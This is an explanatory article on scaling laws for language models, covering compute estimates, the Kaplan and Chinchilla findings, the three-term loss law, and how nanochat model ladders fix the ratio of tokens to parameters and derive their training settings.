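# Scaling-law experiments on small language models: model ladders trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

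## Loss, compute and the laws that relate them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Larger models trained on more text make better predictions but cost more to train. Researchers therefore train small models first, measure how the prediction error falls as models and training data grow, and fit formulas called scaling laws to the results. One such experiment is a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size, called rungs, all trained by the same recipe and with the same amount of text relative to their size.

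Most of the vocabulary of scaling laws comes from two papers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls predictably with model size over many orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the earlier paper's main advice and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the revision.

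### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives an average of about four bytes, or roughly four letters, per token for mostly English text.

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are entries in matrices. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the ratio k = D/N is the tokens per parameter (TPP). A model with 400 million parameters that trains on 8 billion tokens has a ratio of 20. Conventions for N differ. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table of vectors that stand for the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The difference hardly matters for a very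 large model, but in a small one the table can be a sizeable share of the parameters, so the two conventions give different ratios for the same run.

Scaling laws describe a model's cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is −ln p. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 13.5%. Researchers normally measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a smoothed training loss. Their runs went through the data less than once, so each token was new to the model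 when the loss was measured.

Nats per token work well within a ladder, since all the rungs share a tokenizer. Between models with different tokenizers they mislead. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to guess, which raises the average without making the model any worse. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

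bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

so a loss of 2.0 at four bytes per token comes to about 0.72 bits per byte. On a set of web pages from the Pile, a public text collection, Chinchilla scored 0.667 and its larger predecessor Gopher 0.691; lower is better. The measure is not perfectly neutral either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that untrained models do not tie under it. A model that guesses evenly among 50,257 tokens of four bytes each scores about 3.9 bits per byte, and one that guesses evenly among the 256 possible bytes scores 8, though both are equally useless.

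### Steps, batches and the settings of a run

At each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a sample of text, called the batch, and backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The batch size is the amount of text in a batch, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. If the rate is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the loss can swing widely or grow out of control. Most language models use the optimizer Adam or a variant of it, which keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale that parameter's movement. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. AdamW is a version of Adam that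 applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* is the public description of one model in a 2026 series from Marin, an open research project. The model trained on 6.96 billion tokens in 53,131 steps. Each step used about 131,000 tokens, in 32 sequences of 4,096. The learning rate rose linearly for the first 10% of training, stayed constant, then fell linearly to zero over the last 20%. The optimizer was an Adam variant that keeps the overall magnitude of each weight matrix fixed, so the recipe has no weight decay. Six years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues used batches four times as large for most of their runs.

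These settings do not appear in scaling laws, which include only size, data and compute. Leaving them out is safe only if each model trains with settings that suit it. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for their smallest models and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for their largest.

### Where C ≈ 6ND comes from

Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that a training run performs. N and D are enough to estimate it well. In the forward pass, where the network turns tokens into predictions, it multiplies each entry of a weight matrix by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

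The backward pass costs twice as much because backpropagation needs two gradients at every matrix. One is the gradient with respect to the weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. The other is the gradient with respect to the numbers that came into the matrix, which the layer before needs in order to compute its own gradients. Each takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, and the total is

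C ≈ 6ND

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, sets out this derivation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the compute operation by operation for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND estimate.

The formula 6ND leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the operation in which a transformer updates each token's representation using those of earlier tokens. Comparing the tokens uses no parameters of its own, and the compute it takes per token grows with the length of text the model reads at once. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to everything else as T/(8d), where T is that length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. At a length of 4,096 tokens, the comparisons add about 6% for a model of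 width 8,192 and 50% for one of width 1,024. If every model in a ladder uses the same sequence length, 6ND therefore understates compute most for the smallest models.

For the Marin model, with 6.70 billion parameters and 6.96 billion training tokens, 6ND is 2.8 × 10²⁰, slightly below the stated compute of 3 × 10²⁰. Most of the difference comes from attention. Adding attention and removing the input embeddings, which the network looks up rather than multiplies, brings the total to 3.0 × 10²⁰.

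A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many parallel blocks, so the N in the formula should count the active parameters, those that any one token uses.

### From a straight line to a line with a floor

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data was plentiful, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95, whether from 10 million to 20 million or from 500 million to a billion. For compute, split as well as possible between model and data, the exponent was −0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend.

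Extended far enough, it reaches a loss near zero, which no model can attain. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would often be unsure of the next word. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data and fitted power laws without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor in. Their formula, the three-term law, is

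L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. In theory it is the entropy of the text. The term A·N^(−α) is the loss due to the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The term B·D^(−β) is the loss due to finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

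Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Their exponents are several times those of Kaplan and colleagues, largely because they describe only the loss above the floor. The constants depend on the data and the tokenizer, so they can't be assumed to hold for another recipe. To show how the formula behaves, the table applies them to a small model and to two large ones, Gopher and Chinchilla. The losses are in nats per token and are calculated from the formula, not measured.

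| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite training | Total, with E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 400 million | 8 billion | 20 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 2.87 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher is so large that more parameters would help it little, and its excess loss comes mostly from too little training. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Its loss is 0.03 higher in the first term and 0.09 lower in the second.

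### How much model, how much data

The compute-optimal way to divide a fixed compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and not quite double the data. Developers of large models broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

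Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between parameters (N) and tokens (D). The estimated exponents on compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for N, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for D. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, which keeps their ratio roughly constant. Chinchilla, the full-scale test, scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

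In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the earlier study counted compute and how it configured the training of its small models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the 2022 work, reports that other groups have also found that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate.

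The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, often quoted as the Chinchilla rule, is less firm than the finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. It is the ratio of the model that Hoffmann and colleagues chose to train. Their methods placed the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they took the upper end, partly for practical reasons. At 40 billion, the same compute would have allowed about 60 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 as an empirical calibration that does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients.

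*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of small and medium-sized production models now typically overtrain on purpose, using far more data than is compute-optimal, while the largest models are still often trained near the optimum. Developers usually overtrain because a smaller model costs less to run. The three-term law has lasted better than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers have since added terms to it for repeated data, numerical precision, the choice of optimizer and many other factors.

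### What a ladder is for

If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed at k, then D = kN and C ≈ 6kN², so choosing the compute determines both the size of the model and the length of its training. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who publishes small open training projects, writes in notes that Kostov (2026) reposted in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* that a developer is optimizing a family of models "controlled by a single dial", the compute. His reason is financial, since a curve fitted to the cheap models gives a developer grounds to expect that the expensive one will perform as forecast. Marin built its series for the same purpose, fitting a curve to the smaller models and testing it on the larger ones.

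A ladder also helps a team judge whether a change to the recipe is worth keeping, which Czech and colleagues list among the main uses of scaling laws. Testing at only one small size can lead the team to choose the wrong change. If one modification cuts A by 15% and another cuts B by 10%, then under the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues the first lowers the loss of the small model in the table slightly more, by 0.072 nats against 0.069. At Chinchilla's size and training length, the second is better, with a gain of 0.016 against 0.013, because with these exponents the loss from finite size shrinks faster than the loss from finite training. Both gains are also less than a quarter of what they were at 400 million parameters, so a team that had tested only at that size would have chosen the weaker change and greatly overestimated its benefit.

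## How a ladder of models is built

To judge a change at several sizes, a team needs models that differ only in scale. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small codebase that trains chat models on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The user chooses the number of layers, and the code calculates the other settings, including the model's width, the amount of training text and the learning rates. Karpathy calls a ladder of these models a miniseries. The first, from January 2026, had models of 10 to 20 layers, and Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026) reported that the whole series took about four hours and cost about $100. Karpathy has since changed several of the rules for calculating the settings. The figures here come from a March 2026 copy of the training script, *nanochat-train / scripts /base_train.py*, except where an older version is used for comparison.

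### One recipe for every rung

All the models in a ladder share an architecture, a data source and a tokenizer. In nanochat, they all use the same layer design, a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and sequences of 2,048 tokens. If one of these changes partway up the ladder, the fitted curve mixes the effect of size with the effect of the change.

Changing the dataset can change the validation text as well as the training text, which is easy to overlook. On 4 March 2026 nanochat switched to ClimbMix, a collection of filtered English web text from Nvidia. The next entry on the project's leaderboard had a validation loss of 0.719 bits per byte, down from 0.746 for the entry before it. Its score on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks, was slightly lower, at 0.257 against 0.260, after a run about a quarter shorter. nanochat takes its held-out text from the same collection as its training text, so the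 loss may have fallen partly because ClimbMix is easier to predict.

In *d16_268m_seed4*, jkminder describes 28 models of 12, 16, 20 and 26 layers, built on a plain version of the nanochat architecture to measure how much results vary between random seeds. Each model trains for 200 tokens per parameter, or about 184 billion tokens for the largest size. The ClimbMix snapshot used for the two smaller sizes does not have that many tokens, so the two larger sizes use a bigger snapshot from the same source. Repeating the smaller snapshot would have been a larger departure from training every size the same way, since the larger models would have trained partly on text they had already seen.

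### One dial for size

A standard transformer layer of width d has four attention matrices with d × d entries each and two feed-forward matrices with d × 4d entries each, or 12d² parameters in all. nanochat makes the width 64 times the depth, so a model with L layers has

12 × (64L)² × L = 49,152 × L³

parameters in its layers. That is 85 million at depth 12 and 393 million at depth 20. Since compute at a fixed ratio grows as N², it grows as the sixth power of the depth, and doubling the depth takes 64 times the compute.

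The actual increase is smaller because of the output head, the matrix that turns the last layer's result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has 32,768 × 64L entries, a number that grows only in proportion to depth. With the head included, going from depth 12 to depth 24 multiplies N by 6.6 and compute by 44. These formulas reproduce jkminder's logged parameter counts exactly, from 110,100,480 at depth 12 to 918,421,504 at depth 26.

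nanochat gives every attention head 128 dimensions, so the width has to be a multiple of 128. Even depths meet this requirement, but at odd depths the script rounds the width up. At depth 13, for example, the width becomes 896 instead of 832, and the layers have 16% more parameters than the formula gives.

The smallest model in a ladder has to be quick enough to train many times, and the largest has to be big enough to expose ideas that work only on small models. In nanochat, a 12-layer model trains in about five minutes. Karpathy reports in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) that tuning at small scale did not carry over and that settings needed checking at the target size. Wang's *Nanochat*, a walk through the code, cites an entry in the project's experiment log from 19 January 2026 in which settings that had won at depth 12 hurt performance at depth 20. Karpathy therefore accepts a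 change only if it works at every depth.

### Which parameters to count

In nanochat, N is the number of parameters in the layers' matrices and the output head, excluding the input embeddings. jkminder calls this count the scaling parameters. One argument for it is that it tracks compute, since the output head is a matrix multiplication and the input embeddings are only a lookup. Karpathy's own reason is that it gave the cleanest scaling laws empirically.

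The vocabulary does not shrink with the model, so the input embeddings and output head make up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. A 4-layer nanochat model would have 3.1 million parameters in its layers and 8.4 million in each of these two tables, which together would make up 84% of the model. In jkminder's plain models, their share is 37% at depth 12 and 11% at depth 26.

Including both tables in N changes the shape of the curve. Between depth 12 and depth 26, the parameters in the layers grow by a factor of 10.2, but the total grows by a factor of only 7.2. If the loss follows a simple power law in N, the same measured fall in loss gives an exponent about 18% larger when N includes both tables. The ratio of tokens to parameters also changes. At 10.5 tokens per scaling parameter, the plain 12-layer model is trained on 8.5 tokens per total parameter and the 26-layer one on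 9.9, so a ladder that holds one ratio constant varies the other.

The full nanochat architecture makes the gap between total and scaling parameters much wider. It adds value embeddings, which are extra vocabulary-sized tables, one for every second layer. The model adds their entries to the numbers that pass through attention, which takes almost no compute. The 12-layer model of this kind in jkminder's *d12_optimized_286m_seed1* has 286 million parameters in total, but the same 110 million scaling parameters as the plain one. At nanochat's ratio of 10.5 tokens per scaling parameter, it trains on 1.16 billion tokens. Applying that ratio to total parameters would give 3.0 billion tokens, about 2.6 times as many.

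Mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem in the feed-forward blocks, which they replace with several smaller ones, called experts. In the layer that Wang describes for nanochat, the inner width of each expert is that of the dense block divided by the number of experts each token uses, so processing a token takes about as much compute as before. For example, a layer of width 768 might have eight routed experts, of which each token uses two, and one shared expert that every token uses. The dense block would have 4.7 million parameters. Each expert has a third of that, so the nine experts have 14.2 million in total, of which each token uses 4.7 million.

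Those 4.7 million are the active parameters. Applying the fixed ratio to total parameters instead would more than double this model's training length. Extra experts still matter, because they usually lower the loss at the same compute. The number of experts, and the number each token uses, should therefore stay the same on every rung. Otherwise active size alone is not enough to characterize a model.

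### From parameters to steps

Once N is known, nanochat derives the rest of a run from it. The reference point is the 12-layer model, on which Karpathy tuned the settings by experiment. Its training length, D₁₂, is 1.16 billion tokens. The rules are:

- **Tokens:** D = 10.5 × N. The first miniseries used 8. Karpathy chose the ratio with an equal-compute sweep.
- **Batch size:** B = 524,288 × (D ÷ D₁₂)^0.383 tokens, rounded to the nearest power of two. The exponent comes from published experiments with AdamW.
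- **Learning rate:** the reference rate × √(B ÷ 524,288). The rates for the embeddings and the output head also shrink with width, by a factor of √(768 ÷ width).
- **Weight decay:** 0.28 × √(B ÷ 524,288) × D₁₂ ÷ D.
- **Steps:** D ÷ B, rounded down.

The weight-decay rule is meant to keep B ÷ (η × λ × D) the same on every rung, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Since η grows with the square root of B, λ must be proportional to √B ÷ D.

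The rules for learning rate and weight decay come from research on AdamW, but nanochat uses AdamW only for the embeddings, the head and a few scalar parameters. It trains the matrices in its layers with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across directions. In the script's comments, Karpathy says he is "blindly following AdamW theory" and hopes that it works for Muon too.

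Applied to five depths, the rules give the following ladder. The last column is the 6ND estimate, without the extra compute for attention.

| Depth | Width | N (millions) | D (billions) | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Weight decay | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 110 | 1.16 | 524,288 | 2,205 | 0.280 | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16 | 1,024 | 235 | 2.47 | 524,288 | 4,704 | 0.131 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
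| 20 | 1,280 | 435 | 4.57 | 1,048,576 | 4,357 | 0.100 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 24 | 1,536 | 730 | 7.66 | 1,048,576 | 7,308 | 0.060 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 26 | 1,664 | 918 | 9.64 | 1,048,576 | 9,196 | 0.047 | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The 20-layer model takes fewer steps than the 16-layer one because the batch size is rounded to a power of two, which runs more efficiently on hardware. Without rounding, the batch would grow smoothly, to 1.34 times the reference at depth 16 and 1.69 times at depth 20. With rounding, it stays constant up to depth 16 and then doubles, and the learning rate rises by 41% at the same point. A small kink in the loss curve between those depths could therefore come from these settings rather than model size.

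The rules also differ between versions of the code. An earlier copy of the script, *nanochat / scripts /base_train.py*, used a batch of 524,288 tokens at every size and a weight decay of 0.2 × (12 ÷ L)². Those rules would have given the 20-layer model half the batch size and a weight decay of 0.072 instead of 0.100. Two 20-layer nanochat models from different months are therefore not the same rung, and models trained with different versions do not form a single ladder.

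### Finishing each run and measuring it

A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving around a good solution without settling into it, so lowering the rate reduces the loss further. nanochat raises the rate over the first 40 steps, holds it constant, and then lowers it linearly to 5% of its peak over the last 65% of the run. The decay therefore starts after about 770 steps for the 12-layer model and about 3,200 for the 26-layer one.

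A checkpoint from the middle of a long run cannot stand in for a finished shorter run, because the learning rate is still high at that point and the loss is worse than a complete schedule would have given with the same number of tokens. Plotting the loss during one run against the compute spent so far therefore gives a training curve rather than a ladder.

A separate full run for every training length takes a lot of compute, so jkminder's ladder branches short side runs off one main run. The main run keeps a constant learning rate for 200 tokens per parameter and saves checkpoints along the way. To get a finished model at, say, 40 tokens per parameter, a side run starts from a checkpoint a little before that mark and lowers the learning rate over 6.8 tokens per parameter, the decay length that nanochat's own rules would give. For the 16-layer model, the main run and twelve side runs total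 about 282 tokens per parameter, whereas twelve full runs to the same marks would have taken 1,140.

The method is slightly imprecise because each side run has to start from the nearest checkpoint. The models nominally trained on 10 tokens per parameter were actually trained on 9.06 at depth 16 and 9.20 at depth 12. jkminder publishes the exact figures, and a fit should use them because the deviation from the nominal ratio is close to a tenth at the low end.

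McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) based their main fits for *Gemstones*, a suite of 22 models, on losses taken at a constant learning rate, which lets every checkpoint count as a data point. They also took checkpoints from up to 100 billion tokens and trained each for a further 10% of its tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Fitting to these models instead noticeably changed the recommended model size.

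nanochat computes the loss in bits per byte on 42 million held-out tokens, every 250 steps and again at the end. The script also records the lowest loss, but the final loss is the better one to use for the ladder, because picking the lowest of many noisy measurements biases the result downward. The choice of held-out text seems not to matter much, as long as every model on the ladder is measured on the same text. When McLeish and colleagues measured their larger models on four collections of web text, the losses rose or fell together from one collection to another, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

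### What a ladder costs

At 20 tokens per parameter, compute comes to 120N², which gives these costs for five rungs, each twice as large as the one before:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2% |
| 200 million | 4 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7% |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 18.8% |
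| 800 million | 16 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 75.1% |

If each model in a ladder has twice as many parameters as the one below it, the largest takes at least three times as much compute to train as all the others together, however many there are. Adding a model with 1.6 billion parameters at the top would take 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and roughly quadruple the total. Training each of the three smallest models ten times, with a different random seed each time, would take less compute than the single 800-million-parameter run. jkminder's ladder accordingly has eight seeds at each of the three smaller sizes and four at the largest.

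Real runs use somewhat more compute than the 6ND formula gives. According to nanochat documentation on Mintlify, a 24-layer model from 29 January 2026, trained at 12 tokens per parameter, used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹, and attention accounts for most of the remaining 13%. At the same speed, the five-rung ladder in the table would take a little over seven hours and cost about $170 at $24 an hour, the rate Karpathy uses for such a machine.

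In *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Dey, Gosal and colleagues at the AI chip maker Cerebras released an early public ladder that ran to much larger sizes, with seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every model at 20 tokens per parameter, following the ratio of Hoffmann and colleagues. The largest model has 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by 6ND it took nearly 14,000 times the compute, about 2.0 × 10²² FLOPs against 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The smaller models supply most of the points on the curve but used a small share of the total compute.

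### Ladders, equal-compute sweeps and matched runs

An equal-compute sweep can use the same models as a ladder, but it holds compute constant and lets the ratio D/N fall as the models get larger, whereas a ladder holds D/N constant and lets compute rise. nanochat's sweep, as documented on Mintlify, trains models of 8 to 20 layers at each of four compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. By the 6ND estimate, the smallest budget gives the 8-layer model about 95 tokens per parameter and the 20-layer model 0.9. The size with the lowest loss lies between these extremes, and a ladder can then use its ratio. On a log-log chart of tokens against parameters, a ladder is a line that slopes up and a sweep is one that slopes down.

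Two runs are compute-matched when they use the same number of FLOPs, and two ladders are compute-matched when each rung of one has a counterpart in the other that uses the same number. Models of equal size are often not matched. If one recipe trains at 20 tokens per parameter and another at 10, a 400-million-parameter model takes twice as many FLOPs under the first. The matching model under the second recipe has 566 million parameters and is trained on 5.7 billion tokens instead of 8 billion, so that both runs use 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

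Matching should use a count of the operations each recipe performs. Short attention windows, for example, reduce the compute per token without changing N, so two models can have equal 6ND but use different amounts of compute. Exact matches are also hard to get because model sizes come in steps. At a fixed ratio, nanochat's 18-layer model uses 1.9 times as much compute as its 16-layer model. The script can train a model to a chosen number of FLOPs, but this moves the model off the ladder's ratio. Comparing the two ladders' fitted curves at the same compute avoids both problems.

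### Why the shape has to stay fixed

A model with a given number of parameters can be wide and shallow or narrow and deep. nanochat fixes the shape by setting width to 64 times depth. McLeish and colleagues studied what happens without such a rule. Their 22 models have from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. They trained each model for 350 billion tokens. In the group with about 1 billion parameters, one model has 8 layers of width 2,560, another has 18 of width 1,792, and the deepest has 36 of width 1,280.

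A model's shape affects its training compute even when N and D are fixed. McLeish and colleagues found that 6 FLOPs per parameter per token was too crude an estimate for very wide and very narrow models, so they wrote their own counting function. The estimate of attention's compute in How To Scale Your Model explains why. At their sequence length of 2,048 tokens, comparing tokens with each other adds about 8% to the compute of a model of width 3,072, but doubles the compute of a model of width 256.

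Shape also affects the loss. At a similar number of FLOPs, the deeper models reached a lower loss and scored higher on benchmarks. When McLeish and colleagues counted GPU hours instead, the wider models did better. They attribute this to how they divided the work between GPUs, which suits wide models, so the GPU-hour result may not hold for other training systems. If the rungs of a ladder became narrower or wider towards the top, some of the difference in loss between them would come from shape but would appear to come from size.

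Differences in model shape also affect the fitted law, though less obviously. Hoffmann and colleagues found the best model size for each amount of compute by dividing the compute axis into narrow bands and keeping the model with the lowest loss in each. This works when all the models have similar shapes, because every size is then the best choice at some amount of compute. When shapes vary, some models are never the best choice, and if a band contains only poor models, the method still keeps one of them. McLeish and colleagues instead fitted only the models on the lower edge of the convex hull of all the points.

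McLeish and colleagues summarize each fit with an exponent s, where the best number of parameters N grows with compute C as C^s. Since the number of tokens D is C ÷ 6N, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^(1−2s), and s = 0.5 keeps it constant. Fitting the lower boundary gave s = 0.46, which raises the best ratio by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in compute. Fitting the three-term law to the same checkpoints gave s = 0.70, which cuts the ratio by 60% for the same increase. When they used only the checkpoints after 120 billion tokens, the boundary method gave 0.80 instead of 0.46.

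They also tested how much the fit depends on which models it includes. Choshen and colleagues (2024) had advised that five models are ample for fitting a scaling law. McLeish and colleagues picked five of their own models that resembled five of Hoffmann and colleagues' in size and shape, chose checkpoints with similar token counts, and fitted the three-term law to each group of five. Using five models instead of the full data changed the exponent from 0.70 to 0.63 on their own data and from 0.51 to 0.61 on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. With an exponent of 0.61, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall by about 40% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas with 0.51 it would stay nearly constant.

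## How the ratio of tokens to parameters is chosen

A single ratio of tokens to parameters can be compute-optimal for every model in a ladder only if the best ratio stays constant as compute grows. Whether it does depends on the exponents that McLeish and colleagues estimated. If the best ratio changes, most models in a fixed-ratio ladder will not be trained at their best ratio. The three-term law gives both the size of that change and the increase in loss from training at a different ratio.

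### The best split of a compute budget

Suppose a run spends its whole budget, so that 6ND = C. Making the model 1% larger then means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The loss from finite size, A·N^(−α), falls by about α% of its value, and the loss from finite training, B·D^(−β), rises by about β% of its value. Enlarging the model pays as long as the fall exceeds the rise, so at the best split the two are equal:

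α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the compute-optimal model size, N∗. The compute-optimal number of tokens, D∗, and the ratio between them, k∗, follow from it:

N∗ = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D∗ = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

k∗ = D∗/N∗ = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

N∗ grows faster with compute when β is larger, because a large β means that the loss from finite training shrinks quickly as D grows, so a smaller share of any extra compute needs to go into tokens.

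When α = β, the exponent on compute in the last formula is zero, so the best ratio is the same at every budget. This is the main argument for building a ladder at one ratio. With the exponents published by Hoffmann and colleagues (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the best ratio rises as C^0.097. It increases by 25% for each tenfold increase in compute and triples over five such increases.

It is not even certain whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls as compute increases. Czech and colleagues refitted the scaling law to 217 data points from the Chinchilla study, all below 10²¹ FLOPs, and got α = 0.351 and β = 0.459. Because β is larger than α in this fit, the best ratio falls by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. The table gives the best number of tokens per parameter under each set of constants.

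| Compute (FLOPs) | Published constants | Refit by Czech and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 36 |
| 10¹⁹ | 32 | 27 |
| 10²⁰ | 40 | 20 |
| 10²¹ | 50 | 14 |
| 10²⁴ | 98 | 6 |

At the scale of a small ladder, the two fits give ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of two or less. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, a thousand times the compute of the refitted runs, the ratios differ by a factor of 17. Neither fit gives 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's training compute of about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

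### Why a ladder keeps to one ratio

With D = kN, the three-term law becomes E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β), which depends on N alone. If the exponents are equal, the two power-law terms merge and the loss is

L = E + K·C^(−α/2)

where K combines A, B and k. A team can fit these three constants to a handful of final losses and read off a forecast for any larger budget. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, write that the leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on compute curves of this kind, and they give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of one that holds the ratio fixed.

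Letting the ratio vary across a series of models could distort the estimate of the loss floor. If every model trained on the same 8 billion tokens, the loss under the published constants would level off at 2.38 however large the models became, because 0.69 nats of loss from finite training would remain. A curve fitted to those models would put the floor at about 2.38 instead of 1.69.

A fixed ratio also makes the best batch size and weight decay change smoothly up the ladder, because both depend on training length, which the ratio ties to model size.

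The evidence that the exponents are equal is mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues' sweeps suggested that they are, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both are 1/3 for language models in general. The compute-optimal loss above the floor would then fall as C^(−1/6), which the paper checks against the Chinchilla models and against Farseer, a 2025 collection of several hundred runs. Videau and colleagues also analysed Farseer's runs and found that the best ratio falls as compute grows. Both readings can look reasonable on the same runs because small differences between exponents are hard to see in a plot of loss, even though they greatly change a forecast of the ratio.

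### What a wrong ratio costs

The cost has a simple form when α = β. At the best split, the loss from finite size and the loss from finite training are then equal, and together they make up the reducible loss R. Training at the same compute but at a ratio k instead of k∗ multiplies the number of parameters by √(k∗/k) and the number of tokens by √(k/k∗). One half of R shrinks and the other grows, and the sum is

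R · ½[(k/k∗)^(α/2) + (k/k∗)^(−α/2)] = R · cosh((α/2)·ln(k/k∗))

Since R itself falls as C^(−α/2), a run at the wrong ratio needs cosh((α/2)·ln(k/k∗))^(2/α) times the compute to reach the same loss. At α = 0.31, midway between the two published exponents, the costs are:

| Ratio off by a factor of | Rise in reducible loss | Extra compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 10% |
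| 5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 360% |

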